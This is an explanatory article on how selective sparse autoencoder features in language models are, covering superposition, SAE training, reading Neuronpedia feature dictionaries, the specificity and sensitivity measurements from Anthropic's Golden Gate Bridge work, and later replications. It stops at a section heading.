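# Concept features in language models: how selective they are and how to read a feature dictionary

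## What a feature is and how its selectivity is measured

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It does this by arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for. Since 2023, they have relied heavily on *features*, which are directions in the space of a model's internal numbers. They study each feature as a candidate for one concept, such as a bridge, sadness or gender. Companies and academic groups publish *feature dictionaries*, which list all the features they learned for one place in one model, usually with example texts and a short label for each. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts many of these dictionaries, offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors.

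A dictionary entry alone often doesn't show how accurately its label describes the feature. A feature labelled "sadness" may be active where a text is about sadness and inactive elsewhere, or it may fit that description only partly or not at all. To see why the entry isn't enough, readers need to know where features come from and how to count the cases where a feature's activity matches its label and the cases where it doesn't.

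### Tokens, layers and neurons

A model first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer read from the same running vector, called the *residual stream*, and add their result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that the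 earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The hidden units inside an MLP layer are the model's *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The simplest example is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have already written to the stream as it has dimensions. *Activation* means both the numbers that a model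 computes for one token at one layer and how strongly a single neuron or feature is present there.

We have no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to mean anything in particular, because if we rotated the whole space and every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave the same. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which distinguishes its axis from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. If any ready-made unit in the model lined up with a single concept, we would expect it to be the neuron.

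### Why neurons mix concepts

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an earlier finding that a neuron in an image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, while neuroscientists usually speak of "mixed selectivity" (*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022).

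The leading explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*. It starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction, which need not coincide with any neuron. An activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is then approximately a sum,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

in which $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ the strength with which that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Now, a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into it grows exponentially with $n$, and a model that makes do with these can store many more concepts than it has neurons. Any one neuron then has a share in many directions and reacts to many unrelated things.

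Overlapping directions cause interference, which means that when one concept is present, others whose directions overlap slightly with it also appear slightly present. This matters less if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference in a toy network with five features and only two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees)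 on each of its two neighbours, which causes errors unless the network filters it out.

According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the superposition hypothesis requires far fewer active features at any moment than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. On this view, a polysemantic neuron may be useful and need not be a defect of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a possible efficient code when space is limited, and names rare features as the natural candidates for this coding.

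Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition could not occur and still found neurons that mixed concepts. A small example illustrates their explanation. A model with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token after one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model is certain about A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, find the theory of superposition useful in practice but concede that it remains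 little tested, and some later researchers have found neurons more readable than the usual account implies.

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. The second, only properties that humans understand, is too narrow because a model might detect something that people don't yet understand. They lean towards the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Without an agreed definition, nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. Most studies use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space, with a rule for how strongly it is active. This usage leaves open which concept, if any, the direction tracks.

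### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the model's activations after the model itself is finished. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature. In the version of Templeton and colleagues this is

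$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right).$$

The second half, the decoder, uses these strengths to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_F + \mathbf{b}^{dec}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token. It has $D$ numbers, which the researchers first rescale so that the average squared length of the vectors is $D$. The number of features, $F$, is much larger than $D$. For each feature $i$, the encoder compares $\mathbf{x}$ with the weight vector $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$ and adds an offset $b^{enc}_i$. When the offset is negative, the feature is active only if the match is strong enough to outweigh it, because the ReLU turns weaker matches into exact zeros. In the decoder, $\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i$ is the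 vector that feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is a constant added to every reconstruction.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i\rVert_2\right].$$

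Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the training tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature strengths, each multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer or weaker active features but more reconstruction error. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector long. Templeton and colleagues use the product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\lVert\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i\rVert_2$ as the feature's activation, and the decoder vector, scaled to length one, as its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$.

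"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained SAEs with between 1 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

The loss favours accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't refer to concepts, so readable features are a by-product that researchers hope for and often get. Stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse directions exist, but Bricken and colleagues passed them over partly because such a method might extract features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has much the same architecture as the model's own MLP layers. The sparsity penalty also makes nonzero activations systematically too small. Many later dictionaries, including those from Google DeepMind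 for its Gemma models, use the JumpReLU, a variant of the ReLU that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest at full size.

A *concept vector* comes about in the opposite order. The researcher picks the concept first, collects texts that contain it and texts that do not, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}}.$$

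An early example of a concept vector is the gender direction, the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman". A concept vector is named before it is built, but it may also capture whatever else the chosen texts have in common. If all the sad texts are about funerals, the vector will contain funerals as well. An SAE feature has no name until someone looks at it, and the name they give it may be wrong. Templeton and colleagues tried both methods for a few concepts, building difference vectors from the same positive and negative examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret the difference vectors from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases could not use them to change the model's behaviour as expected. They point out that they had only a few examples for each concept, so these results are weak evidence about vectors built from large sets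 of texts.

### What a dictionary entry contains

Feature 864 in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is a typical entry on Neuronpedia. It belongs to a dictionary of 16,384 features and has the label "emotions related to grief and loss". The entry lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, including "sad" (1.47), "sadness" (1.44) and "mourning" (1.33), and those whose logits it lowers most, which look like noise ("newBuilder", −0.83). The feature's density is 0.379%, so it is active on about one token in 264. The dashboard lists a sample of 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. At that density, the feature would be active on nearly 18,000 tokens in the sample, too many for a reader to look through.

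Readers look at the *top-activating examples*, the texts from the sample on which the feature is most active. The *activation histogram* covers the whole range of activation and gives the number of tokens at each strength. The two can leave very different impressions. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens where the activation is above 5, so from the top examples alone one would take the feature for a near-perfect detector. Where the feature is barely active, the share is 25%.

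The *promoted tokens* are computed from the model's weights, not from texts. Multiplying the feature's direction by the output weights shows which logits go up and which go down. In a model with many layers, this captures only the feature's direct effect on the output and omits its effects through later layers, which may be large for a feature as early as layer 4. The promoted tokens can also differ from the label. One Neuronpedia entry has the label "HTML markup and formatting elements" but the promoted tokens "Usage", "Example" and "See". The feature may be active on markup just before a heading, which would explain both, but the entry does not establish this.

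The *label* is the part furthest removed from the model. According to Neuronpedia's user guide, *SAE Features*, a language model writes it after reading the top activations, and some labels also have a score from a language model's test of the description. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress that such labels are based only on activations, not on what the feature does to the model's output. A different labelling model may also produce a different label. For a feature in layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows "emotional responses and sentiments related to personal experiences", from GPT-4o mini, and "sadness and pain", from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by a method that, judging by its name, also takes the promoted tokens into account. Joy at a wedding would fit only the first label. The promoted tokens include the Spanish for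 "to cry" and the Indonesian for "sad", which supports the narrower label, but the top token is "ProtoMessage", a programming term.

Neuronpedia also lets users test any feature live on a text of their own, for instance to check a theory about how it behaves.

### Steering

None of this tests what happens to the output when the feature changes. For that, researchers use *steering*. While the model runs, they replace the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer with

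$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of the feature, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is a strength of their choosing. A positive $\alpha$ adds more of the feature and a negative one takes some away. If the feature's current activation is $a$, then $\alpha = -a$ removes it altogether (*ablation*), and $\alpha = c - a$ holds it at a fixed value $c$ (*clamping*). The formula applies to concept vectors just as well.

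*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of new dictionaries, gives an example of switching features on. The unmodified model replies that it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with a set of "pirate" features switched on, it names plundering for treasure as its favourite activity. Ablation tests a feature by removing it. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic script feature while a model was processing an Arabic passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and somewhat better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts share.

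Ronge and colleagues adopt a standard from earlier work by Freiesleben for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the output. A feature can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Specificity and sensitivity

The *selectivity* of a feature is how closely it follows one concept and nothing else. It has two measures. *Specificity* is the share of the feature's activations that occur where the concept is present. *Sensitivity* is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active. These are also called precision and recall, respectively.

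Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 of 1,000,000 sampled tokens, and a feature fires on 800 of those 1,000 and on 400 others. Its specificity is 800 out of 1,200, or 67%, and its sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Suppose a higher threshold, which counts only stronger activations as firing, leaves 200 firings, all on tokens where the concept is present. Specificity then rises to 100% and sensitivity falls to 20%.

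| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, concept present | 800 | 200 |
| Fires, concept absent | 400 | 0 |
| Does not fire, concept present | 200 | 800 |
| Does not fire, concept absent | 998,600 | 999,000 |
| Specificity (precision) | 67% | 100% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80% | 20% |
| True negative rate | 99.96% | 100% |

Both columns describe the same feature in the same model. Anyone who reports specificity alone can make this feature look perfect by setting the threshold high enough, and listing only its top-activating examples amounts to setting a very high threshold.

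Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both use "specificity" for the share of a feature's firings that are correct. In statistics and medicine, the word usually means the true negative rate, shown in the last row of the table, which is the share of places *without* the concept at which the feature stays inactive. In the first column that rate is 99.96% (998,600 out of 999,000), even though one firing in three is wrong. It is so high because almost every token lacks the concept. A feature that fired on 1,200 tokens at random would hit the concept about once and still have a true negative rate of 99.88%.

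How common the concept is also affects how to interpret specificity. In the example, chance alone would give 0.1%, so 67% is more than 600 times better than chance. The Arabic feature's 81% is also more than 600 times its chance level of 0.13%. A ratio that large rules out a feature unrelated to the concept, but the feature could still fire on several other things.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. One collects places where the feature is active and judges whether the concept is present. Character codes are enough to determine this for Arabic script, but a person or a language model has to judge abstract concepts. To measure sensitivity, one has to collect, without looking at the feature, places where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues report that this was harder, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way and because a feature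 may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. A miss is also not necessarily a fault, since another feature may cover the same instance. For example, the Arabic feature is inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic feature is active in exactly those places.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured misses on a large scale without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had a language model write 10 new texts of the same kind, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, and 23 by at most a fifth. Human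 judges who did not know which texts were which rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate features as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples, which suggests that the misses were mostly not due to poor imitations. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

Severe failure thus affected only about 6% of the features that looked most readable. The true share could be higher, since the method had to exclude rare features and those that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features. A more important limit here is that Tian and colleagues measure whether a feature fires on texts like its own examples, not whether it fires on the concept in its label. A feature labeled "sadness" whose examples all come from funerals could score 100% on their test and miss sadness everywhere else.

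A *context-bound* feature is active for a concept only in combination with something else, so that the concept acts as a modifier. A *standalone* feature is active for the concept whatever else the text is about. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens that express sadness occur in accounts of funerals, and that a feature fires on 90 of these and on nothing else. Its specificity for sadness is 100%, so the label "sadness" will look right in every example where the feature fires. But its sensitivity is 9% for sadness and 90% for sadness at funerals. "Sadness at funerals" is therefore the accurate label, which can only be discovered by counting the sadness tokens on which the feature doesn't fire.

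Studies published between 2024 and 2026 include enough of these measurements to examine how selective features are in practice, whether emotions and social categories have their own features or appear only in features tied to particular contexts, and what a reader can infer from a dictionary entry.

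## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the test of specificity

Until 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders mostly on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May of that year, Templeton and colleagues published a test on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then offering to customers. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so it takes less compute to work with, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

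Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. They count a feature as *dead* if it is inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live features.

### Four features and a rubric

Templeton and colleagues examined four features closely. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain sciences come from the largest dictionary, and those for popular tourist attractions and for transit infrastructure come from the smallest. The researchers proposed a description of each feature based on its top-activating examples. They then had to show that the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active, even weakly.

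Character codes can't show whether a text is about a concept such as brain sciences, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model judge the texts. They sampled roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from the dictionary's training data. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then used a rubric to grade from 0 to 3 how well the feature's description matched each text that activated it. The researchers checked a number of grades by hand and plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation, which shows how specific the feature is at each level.

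Opus judged all the texts with strong activations to be highly consistent with the feature descriptions, and its grades fell as activation weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature is broader, firing strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on text such as assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. All four features also fired on relevant images, although the dictionaries had learned from text alone, so the features can't be detectors of particular words only.

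Steering also supported the descriptions. When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. These values are far outside the normal range. The results are good evidence of what a feature's direction represents for the rest of the model, but weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

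### Why weak activations are less specific

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall in specificity, and which one is right affects how a reader of a dictionary should interpret weak activations. Activation strength may reflect how likely it is that the concept is present, or how central an example is, so that another San Francisco landmark activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature weakly. In either case, weak activations carry information. Alternatively, the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another, and weak activations would then be partly errors. The feature's description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

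The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations fall on related places, so random noise alone can't explain them. The feature could represent the bridge by degrees, or it could be picking up interference from other features. The features closest to it in direction include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, so we would expect weak activations on San Francisco landmarks under either explanation.

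Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations. The largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and setting small ones to zero improved specificity without adding much reconstruction error. Many later dictionaries have a built-in threshold that zeroes small activations, which reduces sensitivity if some of them were correct.

### Chosen features and random ones

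The four features are not a representative sample. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these features for their straightforward interpretations, which make automatic grading more reliable. They also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then used it to predict activations on further texts. These predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. Random features also scored significantly higher on the specificity rubric than neurons in the previous layer.

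Both results compare features with neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a feature can be much more specific than a neuron and still be much less specific than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The comparison therefore doesn't show what share of the dictionary is as readable as the four chosen examples. Outside researchers cannot measure that share on the same model because Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights. Ronge and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 for their 2026 replication.

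For more complex features, Templeton and colleagues refined the description by trying out inputs. One feature in the smallest dictionary fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python function. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It stayed inactive on typos in English prose, so it didn't represent typos in general, and it fired on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. Each step changed one thing about the input to check whether the feature still fired, which isn't possible with only a list of top-activating examples. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code. They don't claim that it covers all code errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds.

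### Which known things have a feature

A dictionary may also lack a feature for something the model can talk about. To check for such gaps, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five features most active on the phrase's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count, but one that said "especially" Feynman just barely did.

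Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in its largest dictionary.

Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The last column of the table applies this rule.

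| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Concept frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million tokens |

A dictionary would thus need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Chris Olah makes a similar estimate in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes, using San Francisco as his example. The largest dictionary has features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he concludes that the model has at least a hundred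 times as many features as the researchers had found.

The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The check also relies on written explanations, so a borough counts as missing if its feature's explanation is too general, and as covered even if its feature fires on only a few mentions of it.

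### Sensitivity to the concept in the label

Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity and ran only a basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every case, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge across languages, but the test was about as easy as possible because the sentence defines the bridge.

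Two months later, three members of the team reported a harder test in the same July notes from Anthropic. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each of the four concepts was. This avoids having to generate unbiased examples, because the model only has to recognise the concept where it occurs. For snippets rated 9 or 10, they checked whether the concept's feature was active on any token.

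This criterion is lenient, but the features mostly failed it. There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three were inactive in most of the snippets about their concepts, including these:

| Feature | Fires on | Inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Neuroscience books and courses, psychology, related philosophy | Molecules that inhibit the growth of nerve fibres through scars (rated 10) |
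| Transit infrastructure | Trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges | City ring roads and tunnel-building methods (rated 9) |
| Popular tourist attractions | The Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel | The history of Angkor Wat (rated 9) |

"Talk about the study of the mind" may describe the brain sciences feature better than "brain sciences" does. Many of its published examples come from people recommending books on the brain or asking whether to study neuroscience, while the text on which it failed to fire is actual neuroscience. The specificity test could not have revealed this because it used only texts on which the feature had fired.

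Searching the dictionaries for more sensitive features helped only partly. The feature that fired on the most brain science snippets seems to respond to descriptions of experiments with human subjects, whether or not they concern the brain. The best one for transit was hard to interpret. The search found a good candidate only for tourist attractions. That feature represents the history of such places and was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10. The team also found features that fire on some of the text the original features missed, such as one that fires close to the word "brain", where the original brain sciences feature often doesn't. Anthropic takes this as a sign that several features together represent a broad concept, but the team could not account for all clear instances this way.

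A month later, the August edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that features often fire on one text and not on another that fits their description equally well. A "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure this, the researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. When a feature fired on only one sentence of a pair, Claude had to use the feature's examples to guess which sentence it was. One version of the resulting score gives more weight to strong activations. This is reasonable if strong activations matter most, but a dictionary can then score well even if its weak activations remain hard to explain.

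### Sensitivity to texts like a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues generated their test texts from a feature's examples alone because, in early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 examples, of which ten were the feature's strongest and five came from a sample that favoured strong activations.

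In the dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity was only weakly correlated with the automated interpretability score (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a feature fires (−0.06). Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 fired on none of the new texts generated for them. For three of these, the cause may be that the texts opened with the words that should have activated the feature, so no context came before them.

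Tian and colleagues then compared 29 dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a smaller open model. Adjusting for how often features fire did not change the trend in the Gemma comparison. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a general one on some of the general feature's instances. The averages probably overstate the sensitivity of the larger dictionaries, because features were included only if they fired on shortened versions of their own examples. This requirement excluded 51% of the features tested at the smallest size and 79% at the largest.

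Tian and colleagues tested each feature against its own examples rather than its label, which may explain why their averages of around 0.9 seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that features mostly miss their concepts. A feature that reliably fires on recommendations of neuroscience books would score well on their test and badly on Anthropic's. On this reading, much of the sensitivity problem arises because labels are broader than the features they describe.

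### Measurements from 2026

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity by rewording a text on which a feature fires, without changing its meaning, and checking whether the feature still fired. They used *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input and set the others to zero. With 3,072 features and $k=32$ on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, features they class as rare still fired after rewording 65.0% of the time. With 12,288 features and $k=128$, this fell to 58.5%. Common features still fired 99.8% and 95.6% of the time, respectively.

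When Huang and colleagues varied the two settings separately, the number of active features mattered much more than dictionary size. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the dictionary size made a difference of about two percentage points. Features just above the cutoff for being kept by the SAE are easily displaced by others after a small change in wording. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared under paraphrase, against 0.6% of those farthest from it. A weak activation in a TopK dictionary is therefore a poor guide to what a paraphrase of the same text would activate. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps features near the cutoff above their competitors. This raised survival from 46.7% to 55.5% on a separate set of GPT-2 texts but gave no improvement on Gemma 2 9B.

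Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that average sensitivity at a given dictionary size is higher when more features are active. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues tested individual tokens. The fall that Huang and colleagues found is concentrated in rare features, many of which Tian and colleagues had to leave out. Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test, because some features may respond to a particular wording and should stop firing when it changes.

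With artificial data, researchers know what each feature should fire on because they decide in advance which features are present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that having more features active raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, in line with Tian and colleagues. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines specificity and sensitivity, and is high only if both are high. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully. Imprecise labels can't explain this gap, since the test involves none.

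*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), another experiment on artificial data, combined pairs of concepts in one input. Few unexpected features appeared, but some features that were active for one of the concepts alone were inactive for the pair. This loss was clearest with only 10 true features. It was smaller with 50 or 100, especially in larger dictionaries. The paper considers the setting with 100 true features the most realistic.

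## Coffee, coffins and reasoning: features that follow words rather than concepts

When a feature stays inactive on text that its label describes, the label may be wrong. No one can describe millions of features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Ronge and colleagues quote a summary of the usual procedure from an early paper on sparse autoencoders (Cunningham et al., 2023). A language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's *interpretability score*.

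### What the score can miss

Suppose a feature fires on the letters "coff" in any word. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it fires 1,000 times, 950 times on coffee and 50 times on coffins. A labelling model that reads 20 of these examples at random has a 36% chance of seeing no coffins, and it may write the label "references to coffee". Predictions based on this label are wrong on only 50 of the 100,000 tokens, and their correlation with the feature's actual firing is 0.97. The label scores almost perfectly because coffins are rare in the sample, even though the feature follows a string of letters rather than the concept of coffee.

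The score can also fail to show that a label is too broad. For example, a feature labeled "sadness" might fire only on sadness at funerals, but a few random texts will seldom include sadness in other settings to expose the error. The score doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output either, so some researchers write labels based on those effects instead. Even features from untrained models with random weights can get high scores.

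### Features that match their labels

To replicate Anthropic's results, Ronge and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini.

The feature chosen as a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature is in layer 18 and has the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, it fires on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It also fires on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage, so it can't be detecting just one English word.

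To test specificity, they wrote four sentences for each of the four grades in Anthropic's rubric, from irrelevant (quantum fluctuations) to a clean match (a man sipping a cappuccino in a coffeehouse). Both the highest and the average activation rose with each grade. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but it rests on 16 sentences instead of roughly 1,000 activations per feature. The coffee vocabulary also gets stronger as the grade rises. Grade 1 sentences mention bistros and takeaway cups, grade 2 sentences a latte or a macchiato, and grade 3 sentences mostly coffee itself. A feature that detects coffee words would therefore pass this test as easily as one that represents the topic.

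Steering also worked. Turning up the coffee feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With the feature turned down, a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil ended in "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

A more abstract feature in layer 17 is labeled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". It fires strongly on "regret", "grief", "sorrow" and "sadness", and more weakly on words such as "ache" and "heart". When Ronge and colleagues amplified it and asked the model to continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was", the model wrote about the day the narrator went blind. Without steering, it wrote about meeting a loved one.

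This is good evidence that the feature has to do with sadness. But the passage used to show its activations is all about loss and names an emotion in every sentence. We can't tell from it whether the feature would fire on sadness that no one names, such as a widower laying the table for two, or on sadness unrelated to loss, so we don't know whether this is a standalone feature for sadness.

### Features that follow a word or a few letters

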